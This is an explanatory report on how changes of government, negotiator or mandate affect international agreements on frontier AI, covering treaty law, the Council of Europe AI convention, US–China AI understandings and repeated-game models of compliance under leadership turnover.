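# How changes of government, negotiator or mandate affect international agreements on frontier AI

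## What binds a state on AI, who speaks for it, and what can change

Since 2023, governments have made international commitments on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Few of these are treaties. Most are joint declarations, arrangements between government agencies, or understandings that two leaders reached in a meeting and then announced, sometimes in different words.

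The people who make promises for a state usually hold office for a few years, so any long commitment will go through several rounds of turnover, meaning the replacement of a leader, government, minister or negotiator. Turnover does not always matter, since governments often keep what their predecessors signed and sometimes drop their own promises without any turnover. A commitment's durability is how long it shapes behaviour, which can differ from how long it is legally in force. States may ignore a treaty for decades without leaving it, and officials may follow a declaration that never legally bound them.

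### From instructions to implementation

A treaty goes through more stages than any other commitment, so new people or new instructions have more chances to interfere with it. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, has taken its convention on AI roughly halfway through those stages.

Negotiations begin with a mandate, the instructions and limits that a government gives its negotiators. In the United States, the State Department runs an approval process called the Circular 175 procedure. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan 2023), a study for Congress, describes how officials use it to decide, among other things, whether an agreement should go to the Senate as a treaty. They consider how long the agreement should last and which form Congress prefers. A mandate does not bind other countries, and the government that wrote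 it or any later government can change it at any time.

The next stage is negotiation. Negotiations on the Council of Europe convention took two years and included the EU and 11 non-member states, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. Some of the governments involved are likely to change over a period that long. A government that takes office during negotiations is free to give its delegation new instructions or withdraw it, because there is no agreed text yet.

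Adoption fixes a treaty's wording. At an international conference, this normally takes two thirds of the states present and voting, according to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*. Once the negotiating states have authenticated the text, no state can alter it alone. A government that takes office after this point can stay out or, where the treaty permits, attach a reservation, which excludes or alters certain provisions for that state only. It can also try to persuade the others to make a supplementary agreement. States did this with the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which they adopted in 1982 and revised through a separate agreement in 1994, before the convention had entered into force.

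The law is strictest about who can act for a state when a treaty is signed. A head of state, head of government or foreign minister can sign by virtue of office. Anyone else needs "full powers", a document from one of those three that names the signatory. The United Nations warns in its *Treaty Handbook* (2012) that full powers do not pass to whoever next holds the post, and it advises governments to name at least two people in case one cannot attend. A cabinet reshuffle in the week of a signing ceremony can therefore delay a signature because of paperwork, even if policy has not changed.

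Signing most multilateral treaties does not yet bind a state to carry them out, but it does oblige the state to refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The state consents to be bound through ratification, a formal act that follows signature. Ratification has a domestic step, such as a parliamentary vote, and an international step, the deposit of a signed instrument. Only the deposit establishes the state's consent towards other states. As the UN's Legal Counsel reminded governments in the United Nations' *2025 Treaty Event* (2025), one of the same three officeholders must sign this instrument too, so a negotiator or a technology ministry cannot complete ratification.

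States generally face no deadline for ratifying an agreement they have signed. The period between signature and ratification is probably the stage most exposed to turnover, since a new government that dislikes the text can simply not ratify it. Ratification can also go ahead despite turnover. Commission Vice-President Věra Jourová signed the AI convention for the EU, as Eunews reported, and had left office by the time the European Parliament backed it by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, a count given in Sud.ua's *Європа вводить обов'язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту*. The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026, the Council of Europe (2026) announced.

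A treaty usually enters into force, and so starts to bind its parties, once a set number of states have ratified it. The AI convention needs five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe members, and then a wait of about three months, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. A change of government in one state can therefore delay a treaty for all the others. But if parties later leave and their number falls below the threshold, the treaty stays in force unless its terms provide otherwise.

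Implementation, the last stage, never really ends. Many treaty provisions have no effect in American courts until Congress passes a law to carry them out, and where a treaty and a federal statute conflict, those courts apply whichever is more recent. A legislature can therefore leave a commitment with little effect at home while the state remains bound abroad, and a finance ministry can do the same by no longer paying the staff who implement it.

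### Five changes of people or instructions

A change of head of government has the widest reach, because the new leader appoints the ministers, who instruct everybody else. Its effect may depend on who supports the new leader. A successor from the same party may rely on the same voters and industries as the previous leader. One who relies on different social groups brings a change of supporting coalition, and may therefore have different reasons to keep or drop a promise.

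The ministry in charge of AI talks can change while the leader stays the same, and the change can attract little attention. The choice of ministry determines which experts attend and what other issues are negotiated alongside AI. The American and Chinese governments, for instance, now hold their AI talks within their trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) placed the September meeting in the same round as tariff cuts and a proposed investment council, and UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* names Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as the leads. A foreign or defence ministry would have brought different people and trade-offs.

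Replacing an individual negotiator changes less on paper, since the instructions stay the same, but memory and personal trust are lost. That loss matters most for arrangements that depend on somebody answering a call. When the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, the investor Stephen Wu told AFP that one of the real questions was "who sits at each end" (*What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, The Straits Times).

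A mandate can also change while the same people stay in office. In 1986 the US Congress overrode President Reagan's veto and ordered the Secretary of State to end an air services agreement with South Africa. Reagan's administration complied, and the agreement ended. An observer who looked only for turnover would have missed the change in mandate. The opposite mistake is easier to make. When a commitment ends after a new president takes office, observers may blame the election for a shift that officials had begun a year earlier.

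Finally, an international body may get a new chair or head, who cannot commit any state to anything but may influence which drafts delegates discuss and when. How much personal influence they have depends on the task. The UN Secretary-General is the depositary, or official record-keeper, for more than 550 multilateral treaties. A depositary must act impartially, so a new Secretary-General does not change who is bound by those treaties.

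These changes usually happen close together. A new president may replace the minister, the negotiator and the mandate within a few weeks, which makes it hard to tell afterwards which change affected an agreement.

### Six outcomes

Six things can happen to a commitment after such a change, and several can happen to the same commitment, one after another.

- *Pause*: activity stops, and the parties leave open whether to resume. American and Chinese officials met on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and then let the talks rest.
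- *Reversal*: the government openly renounces the commitment. In June 2017 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement on climate change, which the Obama administration had joined.
- *Renegotiation*: the parties replace or amend the terms. Trump's first administration replaced the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) with a new agreement among the same three countries.
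- *Quiet lapse*: nobody withdraws, but nobody does anything either. The American signature on the Council of Europe convention, from September 2024, may be turning into one.
- *Continuation*: the new people carry on. The US government has applied a maritime boundary agreement with Cuba provisionally, through a series of two-year executive agreements, although the treaty has sat unratified since it went to the Senate in 1978.
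- *Revival*: a government takes up again what it or a predecessor had let drop. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026 the United States and China agreed to a new round of AI safety talks, as Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*.

Quiet lapse is the hardest of these to establish, because it happens when officials stop working towards ratifying an agreement their state has signed, and outsiders often cannot see that. The United States had not ratified the convention by October 2026, but neither had 19 of the other signatories listed in the Dutch government's Treaty Database under *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, and some of those had signed only that year.

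### Legal forms, and how easily a government can drop them

International lawyers call any binding written agreement between states a treaty, whatever its title. American usage reserves the word for agreements that two thirds of the Senate approve and the president then ratifies. Titles are a poor guide to whether an agreement is binding. States often use the word "declaration" to signal that they accept no legal duty, as at Rio in 1992, but the 1984 Joint Declaration of Britain and China on Hong Kong is a treaty. Under the American rules in the eCFR's *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023), the test is whether the parties meant to be legally bound, and vague wording usually suggests that they did not.

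A treaty in force is the hardest kind of commitment for a state to drop. A state that wants to leave normally has to follow the treaty's own withdrawal terms, which often require a notice period before the withdrawal takes effect. Who may decide to withdraw depends on the country's constitution. The US Constitution does not specify who can, and presidents and members of Congress have fought over the question in court.

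An executive agreement is an international agreement that the United States makes without the Senate's two-thirds consent. More than 90% of American agreements take this form, by the estimates that Mulligan cites, and they bind the country internationally just as treaties do. But if a president made the agreement on presidential authority alone, the next president can end it alone. If Congress authorised it, Congress may have set conditions for leaving. The 1948 law on joining the World Health Organization, for example, provides for a year's notice. The Trump administration gave notice in 2020, but a presidential election fell within the year, and President Biden took office and cancelled the withdrawal before it took effect. Trump gave notice again in January 2025, with no presidential election due within the year, and the notice period ran out.

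It is less clear whether a president may leave a trade agreement that Congress approved. In 2018 Justice Department lawyers concluded that Trump could take the country out of NAFTA unless the authorising statute restricted withdrawal. Some scholars objected that the Constitution gives Congress the power over foreign commerce. No court settled the question, because a new agreement replaced NAFTA first.

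A political declaration is a joint statement that creates no legal obligation, so states need no exit procedure to abandon it. The 28 countries and the EU that backed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in November 2023 can each stop acting on it at any time without telling anyone. Reputation and habit hold them to it, and these are sometimes strong constraints. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 had no legal force, but its 35 signatories still treated it as carrying political weight.

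Understandings between leaders are the loosest kind of political commitment, and often have no shared text. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Bessent said they had agreed that "SI" should not be autonomous for major military actions. (SI stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's official term for all AI since September 2026.) The Chinese state news agency reported that Xi called for AI to remain under human control, which is broader and softer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) includes both versions. A successor in either capital could honour one version and break the other. American law does little to make up for the lack of a shared text. Since 2023 the State Department has had to report significant non-binding instruments to Congress, but the rules exempt those that rest on defence or intelligence authorities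 and, in most cases, records of senior officials' meetings that the government publishes within 30 days.

Memoranda between agencies usually cover technical or operational work and need no ratification. Under American rules, an agency's signature can bind the whole country if the text passes the ordinary tests for a binding agreement, even if the document is called a memorandum. Day to day, such an arrangement depends on the agency having staff, money and a reason to keep working with its counterpart. The British and American safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced AI models, have worked under a memorandum since April 2024, and both governments have since renamed their institutes.

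Governments have so far made most of their AI commitments in the forms that are easiest to drop. The table also includes a partnership that the American and Saudi foreign ministries signed in 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *United States and Saudi Arabia announced strategic Artificial Intelligence partnership*, 2025) and a 2024 pledge on nuclear weapons (Centrum.cz, *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*).

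| Commitment | Form | Parties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (November 2023) | Political declaration | 28 countries and the EU | No legal duties, no exit procedure |
| Safety institute memorandum (April 2024) | Memorandum between agencies | United Kingdom, United States | Both institutes since renamed |
| Council of Europe convention on AI (opened September 2024) | Treaty | 21 signatories | Not in force; only the EU had ratified by October 2026 |
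| Human control over nuclear weapons use (November 2024) | Leader-level understanding | United States, China | Biden, who made it with Xi, has left office |
| Strategic AI partnership (November 2025) | Framework signed by foreign ministries | United States, Saudi Arabia | Adopted |
| AI Dialogue and incident channel (September 2026) | Leader-level understanding | United States, China | First round held in September; second scheduled for 27 November |
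| Human control over major military action (November 2026) | Leader-level understanding | United States, China | No public rules on operation or monitoring, according to TechRadar |

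## What the law keeps in force after a change of government

A treaty binds the state that joined it, and the state remains the same legal person when its government changes. A new government therefore inherits every treaty in force when it takes office, including any it campaigned against. The main rules are in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which covers how states make, keep and end treaties with one another. The convention has no rule that ends a state's consent when the government that gave it leaves office.

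The United States signed the Vienna Convention but never ratified it. American officials still accept most of its central rules as customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they consider them legally binding.

### Inherited obligations

Under Article 26, a treaty in force binds its parties, and they must perform it in good faith. Under Article 27, they cannot use their own law as an excuse for failing to do so. So a state remains bound under international law even after a new parliament repeals the statute that gave the treaty effect at home.

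A new government can rarely escape an agreement by arguing that its predecessor never validly agreed to it. Under Article 7 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, other governments can usually assume that a head of state, head of government or foreign minister has authority to sign. A signature by someone without authority has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it. Article 46 covers cases where someone with authority signed but broke a domestic rule, for instance by skipping a required vote in parliament. The state can then escape only if the rule was of fundamental importance and the violation would have been obvious to any other state acting normally and in good faith.

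Nigeria tried this argument against Cameroon at the International Court of Justice. Its head of state, General Yakubu Gowon, had signed a declaration on the two countries' maritime boundary in June 1975 and lost power in a coup the following month. Nigeria later argued that Gowon had needed the approval of the Supreme Military Council. The Court rejected the argument in 2002 (Helfer 2019, *Treaty Exit and Intrabranch Conflict at the Interface of International and Domestic*). It accepted that the rule was fundamental but found that the violation was not obvious, because states have no general duty to keep track of each other's constitutions.

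Article 47 applies similar reasoning to a representative's instructions. A representative who exceeds them when agreeing to a treaty still commits the state, unless the government told the other negotiating states about the limits beforehand. This matters most for agreements that bind on signature, because ratification gives the government a chance to check what its delegation conceded.

National courts can take a different view. In 2017 Ghana's Supreme Court struck down an agreement with the United States to resettle two detainees from Guantánamo Bay, because the president had not put it to parliament. The judges held that other states must check for themselves what Ghana's constitution requires. Parliament then ratified the agreement, so the consequences of leaving it unratified were never tested.

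Sri Lanka never resolved a similar conflict. In 2006 its Supreme Court held that the president had acted unconstitutionally in 1997 by accepting a United Nations procedure for individual human rights complaints. The government has not withdrawn from the procedure, so the commitment is still in force internationally and people still file complaints. But according to Helfer, the government refuses to answer them, so the commitment has almost no effect in the country.

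### Inherited signatures

A new government also inherits treaties that its predecessor signed but did not ratify. Article 18 obliges the state not to defeat such a treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. The article prescribes no form for this, so a short letter is enough.

President Clinton's administration signed the treaty creating the International Criminal Court at the end of 2000. In 2002 President George W. Bush's administration informed the UN that the United States would not become a party, a step that lawyers nicknamed "unsigning". It then negotiated separate agreements with other governments about the court. The administration did not need a domestic vote or have to observe a notice period.

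### Leaving a treaty

A state can withdraw from a treaty under the treaty's own terms or with the consent of all the parties (Article 54). Most treaties have an exit clause, and using one is simple. A senior official, usually the foreign minister, notifies the depositary that the state will leave on a certain date. Few treaties require the state to give reasons. The state can take back the notice until that date (Article 68), so a government that comes to power before then may be able to cancel its predecessor's exit. Leaving ends future obligations but does not excuse earlier violations.

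Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties presumes that states cannot leave a treaty that has no exit clause, unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. Even then, a state must give at least twelve months' notice. Governments under enough pressure have left anyway. The Soviet Union and eight allies left the World Health Organization around 1950, and Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965. As Helfer (2005) points out in *Exiting Treaties*, they all returned within a few years and went along with the pretence that they had only stopped participating for a while. The lack of a legal right to leave may have made it easier for them to come back.

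Helfer counted 1,547 exits from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications, or about one exit for every 21 ratifications. Of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, only 191 (3.5%) had lost at least one party through exit. Even so, from 1975 onwards, a state left a multilateral treaty about once every ten days.

These figures cannot show how much turnover contributed to the exits. The records rarely give a motive, and some exits were routine, as when a state replaced an old labour convention with a newer one. Helfer left out exit notices that states cancelled before taking effect, including any cancelled by a new government. The count also omits states that stay in a treaty but ignore it.

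### Elections and AI progress as a "fundamental change of circumstances"

A government that dislikes a treaty's exit terms, or finds that it has none, might turn to Article 62. This allows a state to leave because of a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if all of the following hold:

- the parties did not foresee the change;
- the earlier circumstances were an essential basis of their consent;
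- the change radically transforms the extent of the obligations still to be performed.

A state cannot use the article to escape a boundary treaty, or if it caused the change by its own breach.

An election does not meet this test. Anyone who negotiates with a democracy knows that it will hold elections, and it would be odd to claim that the parties consented only because a particular politician was in office. Most importantly, an election changes how willing a state is to perform its obligations, but not the extent of those obligations.

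In 1997, the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's argument, one of several, that profound political change justified ending a treaty with Czechoslovakia. The two countries, both then communist, had agreed in 1977 to build a system of dams on the Danube, and Hungary abandoned the project around the fall of communism. The Court found that the political conditions of 1977 were not closely enough connected with a treaty about energy, flood control and navigation. An election defeat is a much smaller change than the collapse of a political system, so it is very unlikely to justify ending a treaty.

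A leap in AI capability is a better candidate, since it changes what the treaty regulates. But negotiators will struggle to claim they did not foresee it. The preamble to the Council of Europe's AI convention mentions accelerating technological developments, and the Council of Europe describes the text as technology-neutral so that it can "stand the test of time". In the Danube case, Hungary also relied on new environmental knowledge, and the Court replied that such developments were not completely unforeseen and that the treaty had clauses to accommodate them. The AI convention has similar clauses, under which its parties are to consult on technological developments and can amend the text.

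The requirement about the extent of obligations may be harder still to meet. If a treaty capped the computing power used to train any one model, and better algorithms later allowed dangerous models below the cap, the treaty would lose much of its value. But nobody's obligations would have grown, so Article 62 would probably not help a state that wanted to leave. A treaty on inspections might give a state a stronger case. If the parties agreed to inspect every highly capable system when there were a dozen, and there were later a hundred thousand, the work would be very different from what they had accepted.

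Under Article 45, a state loses even a valid claim if it carries on as though the treaty remained in force after learning of the change. A new government could therefore be unable to make the claim because its predecessor stayed silent. A state making the claim must also notify the other parties, normally wait at least three months, and try to settle any objection. Because international law construes such claims narrowly, as Helfer notes, a government that can use an ordinary exit clause has little reason to make one.

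### Who may withdraw

Under international law, the officials who can commit a state to a treaty can also withdraw the state from it. Whether their own constitution allows this is a separate question, and often unsettled. Only 43 of 190 written constitutions mention leaving treaties, according to figures in Helfer's 2019 chapter. All but four of those require the legislature to approve at least some exits. Elsewhere the executive has usually acted alone, although some courts and scholars argue that if joining a treaty required parliament's approval, leaving it should too.

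The US Supreme Court has not decided whether a president can withdraw from a treaty without the Senate's consent. In December 1978 President Carter gave notice to end the mutual defence treaty with Taiwan, which the Senate had approved, without asking the Senate. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. The Court dismissed the case, *Goldwater v. Carter*, a year later without ruling on whether Carter had that power, and the treaty ended. Later presidents have treated unilateral withdrawal as within their power, and practice supports them, at least where the treaty's own terms allow withdrawal.

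Britain's Supreme Court has ruled on whether ministers can withdraw from a treaty without Parliament's approval. Theresa May became prime minister in July 2016, a month after the referendum on leaving the European Union, and planned to give notice on the government's own authority. Ministers argued that making and leaving treaties belonged to the prerogative, the powers that they exercise without Parliament. In *Miller*, in January 2017, the Court held that they needed Parliament's approval because leaving would change domestic law and remove rights that people held under it. Parliament approved, and May sent the notice on 29 March. Because the ruling depended on these domestic effects, ministers could probably withdraw from an AI treaty without Parliament's approval if the treaty created no rights in domestic law.

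South Africa's government gave the UN notice on 19 October 2016 that the country was leaving the International Criminal Court. The Democratic Alliance, an opposition party, challenged the decision, and on 22 February 2017 the High Court held the notice unconstitutional because parliament had not approved it. The government obeyed and revoked the notice.

A court's power to stop a withdrawal depends on whether it rules before the withdrawal takes effect and whether the government complies. If South Africa's government had ignored the ruling, the country would have left the treaty on 19 October 2017, though the statute implementing it would have remained in force domestically. The other parties would have had no duty to check whether the withdrawal was constitutional. Legislatures also have limited means of forcing a withdrawal that the executive does not want. Kenya's parliament passed a motion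 in 2013 urging withdrawal from the International Criminal Court, but President Uhuru Kenyatta did not act on it and Kenya remained a member.

### The Council of Europe convention on AI

The first binding treaty on AI lets governments choose how much to do about private companies. The Council of Europe (2024) opened the convention for signature in Vilnius, and its parties undertake to keep AI activities consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. This applies directly to public authorities and to companies acting for them. Each party must also address the risks from other companies, but it can choose whether to apply the convention's principles or take "other appropriate measures". The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also largely excludes research on systems that are not yet available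 for use. Frontier AI work, such as training a new model inside a laboratory, will therefore often fall outside it.

American negotiators had a good deal to do with this. The Biden administration would accept binding rules only for public uses of AI, because it lacked authority from Congress to go further, according to Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*. Britain, Canada and Japan supported it. The European Commission, which had received its own negotiating mandate only in November 2022, wanted the convention to cover companies by default, and largely lost. (On national security the positions were reversed, and the Americans gave way.)

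The United States signed the treaty on 5 September 2024, four months before Biden left office. President Trump then rescinded the executive order on AI that the American negotiating position had matched, and Hoxtell, relying on an interview, called ratification under Trump highly unlikely. The concessions remain in the text, so the other signatories have a treaty that was weakened partly to suit the Biden administration, even though the United States may never join it.

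The convention can still enter into force without the United States. It requires five ratifications, including three from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three. Fifteen of the 21 signatories in the Dutch government's Treaty Database are member states, among them Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine, and none of the fifteen had ratified by October 2026. Four more ratifications would be enough, as long as at least three came from this group. If the last of the four arrived in December 2026, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

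Some published accounts misstate the convention's status. An August 2025 update by BABL AI reported that Britain, France and Norway had ratified it and that it would enter into force on 1 November 2025. In 2026, the Council of Europe's page still listed the EU as the only party, and the Treaty Database shows no ratification by any of the three countries.

The EU took 20 months to ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention after signing it, and the Commission changed in that time. The European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy* (2026) dates the consent vote to 11 March 2026, and the EU deposited its instrument of ratification two months later. Unlike most signatories, the EU had the advantage of a detailed AI law already in force, the AI Act. On ratifying, it declared that it would use the Act to apply the convention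 to private companies.

The American signature now places very few obligations on the United States. Under Article 18, a signatory must only refrain from acts that would defeat the convention's object and purpose. It does not have to carry out the convention, report under it or pass any law. The convention's aims are so general, and its exceptions so wide, that few acts would clearly defeat its object and purpose. Rescinding an executive order or declining to regulate AI companies probably would not. Large-scale use of AI to suppress political opponents might, but it would violate other human rights obligations anyway.

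The Trump administration could end even this duty with a letter, but the Treaty Database listed no American declaration in October 2026. Leaving the signature in place places almost no burden on the administration and would allow a later president to seek ratification without starting again.

States that do ratify the convention can easily leave it. A party can give notice at any time, and its withdrawal takes effect on the first day of the month following a three-month notice period. A withdrawal can therefore take effect before a court rules on it. Under this clause, a notice sent on 19 October 2016 would have taken effect on 1 February 2017, three weeks before the South African judges ruled.

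A new government may not even need to leave the convention to change its commitments on private companies, because parties can amend their declarations about them at any time. It could stop applying the convention's principles to those companies and promise "other appropriate measures" instead. It would remain a party in good standing as long as the new measures still addressed the risks. But the convention permits only one reservation, which concerns the division of powers in federal states, so a government cannot exclude an article it dislikes when it ratifies.

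Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer, calls the convention "expressive hard law". According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, Jimoh argues that it is a binding treaty in form but for now works mainly as a signal, because its institutions have not started work. Governments gain some reputation by signing and can put off the harder part. Once the convention enters into force, a conference of the parties will discuss how to interpret it and how well each party is implementing it. Governments worried about competition in AI may not want to start that process.

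This would explain why so few of the many signatories have ratified, but so would ordinary delay. Parliaments are slow, and five of the signatories signed only in September 2025 or later. A better test will be whether the early signatories with no obvious domestic obstacle, such as Norway, ratify in the next year or two.

### Declarations without an exit

None of these rules apply to political declarations, because the Vienna Convention covers only agreements governed by international law. A new government can drop such a declaration without any formal step.

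Outsiders therefore find it harder to tell whether a government still follows a declaration than whether it is still party to a treaty. If a party leaves the AI convention, the Secretary General of the Council of Europe must notify the other parties and signatories. When a government stops acting on a declaration, its name stays on the list. Hoxtell gives the adherents of the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) as its 38 members, ten other countries and the EU. That number would be the same even if half of them had since elected governments that ignored the principles. Observers have to infer a lapse from an absent delegate, a programme without funding or a new statement that omits the old promise. A later government can resume a declaration's commitments more easily than it could rejoin a treaty, because it needs no vote and no new signature.

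## Why governments keep, abandon or weaken commitments when power changes hands

The law makes most commitments easy to leave, so it only partly explains why some survive an election and others do not. Their survival also depends on what the new leaders and their foreign partners expect to gain or lose. Political scientists and economists have modelled these incentives mostly for trade, climate and security agreements, so applying their models to AI relies on analogy.

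### The successor's choice

A new leader usually answers to different people. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics*, argued that every politician has worked to build a particular coalition of supporters and resists any international deal that would require a different one. He imagined a trade agreement that helped Silicon Valley and hurt the steelworkers of Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. Ronald Reagan could have signed it without losing much support, because he had no hope of winning the steelworkers' votes. Walter Mondale, his Democratic opponent in 1984, might have been unable to sign it. An international limit on training frontier models would also divide voters and industries. A leader who relied on AI companies and their investors would lose support by keeping such a limit, while one who relied on people afraid for their jobs might gain support.

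A new government may also disagree with its predecessor about how dangerous AI is. A government that expects uncontrolled AI development to end in disaster sees little value in winning a race, so it gives up little by accepting limits. One that considers disaster unlikely sees mainly the advantage it is giving up. The two could interpret a treaty the same way and still disagree about whether it was worth having. Beliefs can also change while the same government is in power, for instance after a serious accident.

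A new government must also consider the consequences of leaving an agreement. The formal penalties are usually small, but partners may retaliate, joint projects may end, and companies may already have paid to adapt to the rules. When leaving is easy, a government can credibly threaten to do so and demand better terms. A successor who dislikes an agreement may therefore do better by threatening to leave than by leaving. Britain joined the European Economic Community in 1973 under a Conservative government. Labour took office the next year, having promised a "fundamental re-negotiation", and won concessions in exchange for staying (Buisseret and Bernhardt, 2018, *Reelection and Renegotiation*).

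Much also depends on whether other governments would hold a broken promise against the country or only against the leader who broke it.

### Punishing the leader instead of the country

Theories of cooperation between states often start from the prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Both cheat if they play only once, but if they play repeatedly, each can threaten to stop cooperating for good as soon as the other cheats, a strategy called the grim trigger. In the standard version the players are whole states, so a change of leader makes no difference.

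In *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments*, McGillivray and Smith (2000) direct the threat of punishment at individual leaders instead of states. Under their strategy, a government refuses to cooperate with any leader who has cheated it, but resumes cooperation as soon as someone else takes over. Voters then have a reason to remove a leader who cheats, because removal ends the punishment.

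Jordan is their main example of turnover restoring cooperation. After the Gulf War, the Gulf states cut economic ties with Jordan because King Hussein had refused to enforce sanctions on Iraq. When Hussein died in February 1999, these states quickly offered the new regime money and trade, even though his son Abdullah changed few policies, if any, and nobody had settled the original dispute.

The mathematics shows why this strategy can support more cooperation than the ordinary grim trigger. Call the payoff from cheating alone T, the payoff when both sides cooperate R, and the payoff when neither does P. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a player gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's. Under the ordinary grim trigger, cooperation lasts if

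d ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

McGillivray and Smith use T = 4, R = 3 and P = 2, so d must be at least 1/2. Under leader-specific punishment, a leader who cheats also loses office. If holding office is worth V in each period, the condition becomes

d ≥ (T − R) / (T + V − R).

With V = 10, d needs to be only 1/11. Even very impatient leaders would then keep the agreement, as long as voters in both countries could remove them at a cost of no more than (R − P)d/(1 − d), the value of getting cooperation back. Voters may therefore be glad their leader cheated and still vote the leader out.

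Where removal is difficult, the same strategy produces long disputes that end only when the leader dies or loses power. *The Impact of Leadership Turnover and Domestic Institutions on International Cooperation* extends the argument to agreements of varying depth, in which each side sees only imperfect evidence of what the other did. In this setting, leaders whom citizens can easily replace can commit to deeper and more reliable cooperation. The prospect of losing office makes a democracy's policy less predictable, but it also gives the current leader a reason to keep agreements.

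A leader who cannot stand for re-election has less reason to keep a commitment. *Reelection Incentives and the Sustainability of International Cooperation* (Conconi and Sahuguet) models two countries that last forever but are run by politicians with short, staggered terms. In the model, full cooperation is possible only if those politicians can win re-election. An American president in a second term would be the obvious example, although concern for a party or a reputation might partly replace the wish for another term.

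The main objection to leader-specific punishment is that foreigners still judge a country by what it did under earlier leaders. In *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*, Renshon, Dafoe and Huth ran two survey experiments, one about unnamed countries and one about a crisis between the United States and Iran. They told respondents how a country had behaved in an earlier crisis and varied whether the same leader was still in charge. Past behaviour strongly influenced respondents even when the leader had changed. When the leader was the same, its influence was about half as much again. On these figures, a change of leader removes roughly a third of a country's reputation. However, respondents were judging whether a country would stand firm in a confrontation, and people may reason differently about whether a government will comply with a treaty.

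In the same experiments, leader-specific reputations mattered more when respondents learned that the leader had more influence over policy, which suggests that a fresh start is most likely where leaders have the most influence. Lupton's *Reputation for Resolve* also finds, from archives and surveys, that individual leaders acquire their own reputations. A private understanding between two presidents is therefore more likely to depend on their staying in office than one that hundreds of officials administer.

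McGillivray and Smith also assume that everyone within a country wants the same thing from the agreement, a limitation that matters more for AI. A new leader in their model has no reason to quit a deal that the old leader kept, so the model can explain how turnover repairs cooperation but not how it ruins it.

### How much turnover an agreement can bear

A small change to the repeated game can include that danger. Suppose two states have an agreement on frontier AI. One of them, the partner, has a stable government. In the other, there is a chance h each year that a new government comes to power and quits the agreement permanently. The partner's payoff each year is now R if both comply, T if it cheats alone, and P once there is no agreement.

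It is easiest to measure everything against P. If the partner complies, it gains R − P this year. Next year's gain counts for less, by the factor d because the partner discounts the future, and by the factor 1 − h because the agreement may be gone. The year after counts for less by the same two factors again, and so on. The total is

(R − P) / (1 − d(1 − h)).

If the partner cheats instead, it gains T − P once and nothing afterwards, because the other side then stops complying for good. The partner keeps complying if the first amount is at least as large as the second, which rearranges to

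d(1 − h) ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

This is the ordinary grim-trigger condition with d replaced by d(1 − h), so the risk of a hostile successor abroad has the same effect as impatience at home. Even a partner that cares a great deal about the future will cheat if it does not expect the agreement to last.

The table uses illustrative values of R = 3, P = 1 and d = 0.9. Nobody has measured the payoffs of an AI agreement.

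| T, payoff from cheating alone | Lowest d(1 − h) at which the partner complies | Highest tolerable h | Result at h = 0.10, where d(1 − h) = 0.81 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.44 | Agreement holds |
| 9 | 0.75 | 0.17 | Agreement holds |
| 15 | 0.86 | 0.05 | Agreement fails |

An agreement can survive a 44% chance each year that the other side will quit if cheating brings little gain. When the gain is large, even a 10% chance leads the partner to cheat, although the other side has kept every promise so far and may well continue to. An outside observer would see the agreement collapse without a change of government, and might never connect the collapse with an election that had not yet happened.

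For frontier AI, the most important variable is probably T, the gain from secretly breaking the agreement. T is low if a secret training run would yield only a slightly better chatbot, but high if it might yield a lasting military or economic lead. When T is high, an AI agreement may not survive ordinary politics, even if a similar agreement in most other fields would have.

The same condition can describe a successor deciding whether to stay, and its beliefs about life without the agreement can decide the outcome. With T = 9 and d(1 − h) = 0.81, a government that puts P at 1 complies, because the threshold is 0.75. If its successor thinks having no agreement would be nearly as good, and puts P at 2.5, the threshold rises to 0.92 and the successor quits. A government that feared an unrestrained race enough to put P at −15 would comply even with T at 15. Exit costs can also keep a government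 in, because they reduce what it gains by cheating. In the failing case, with T = 15 and h = 0.10, a one-off cost of 3.5 would be just enough to keep the partner in.

The model treats quitting as permanent, which is too pessimistic if turnover can also restore cooperation. Suppose that a government that quits has a one-in-four chance each year of losing power to one that resumes the agreement, but that the other side never forgives the partner for cheating. Waiting for the agreement to resume is then worth more, and the case with T = 15 holds at h = 0.10 after all. Partners who believe the agreement could resume therefore have a reason not to cheat in the meantime.

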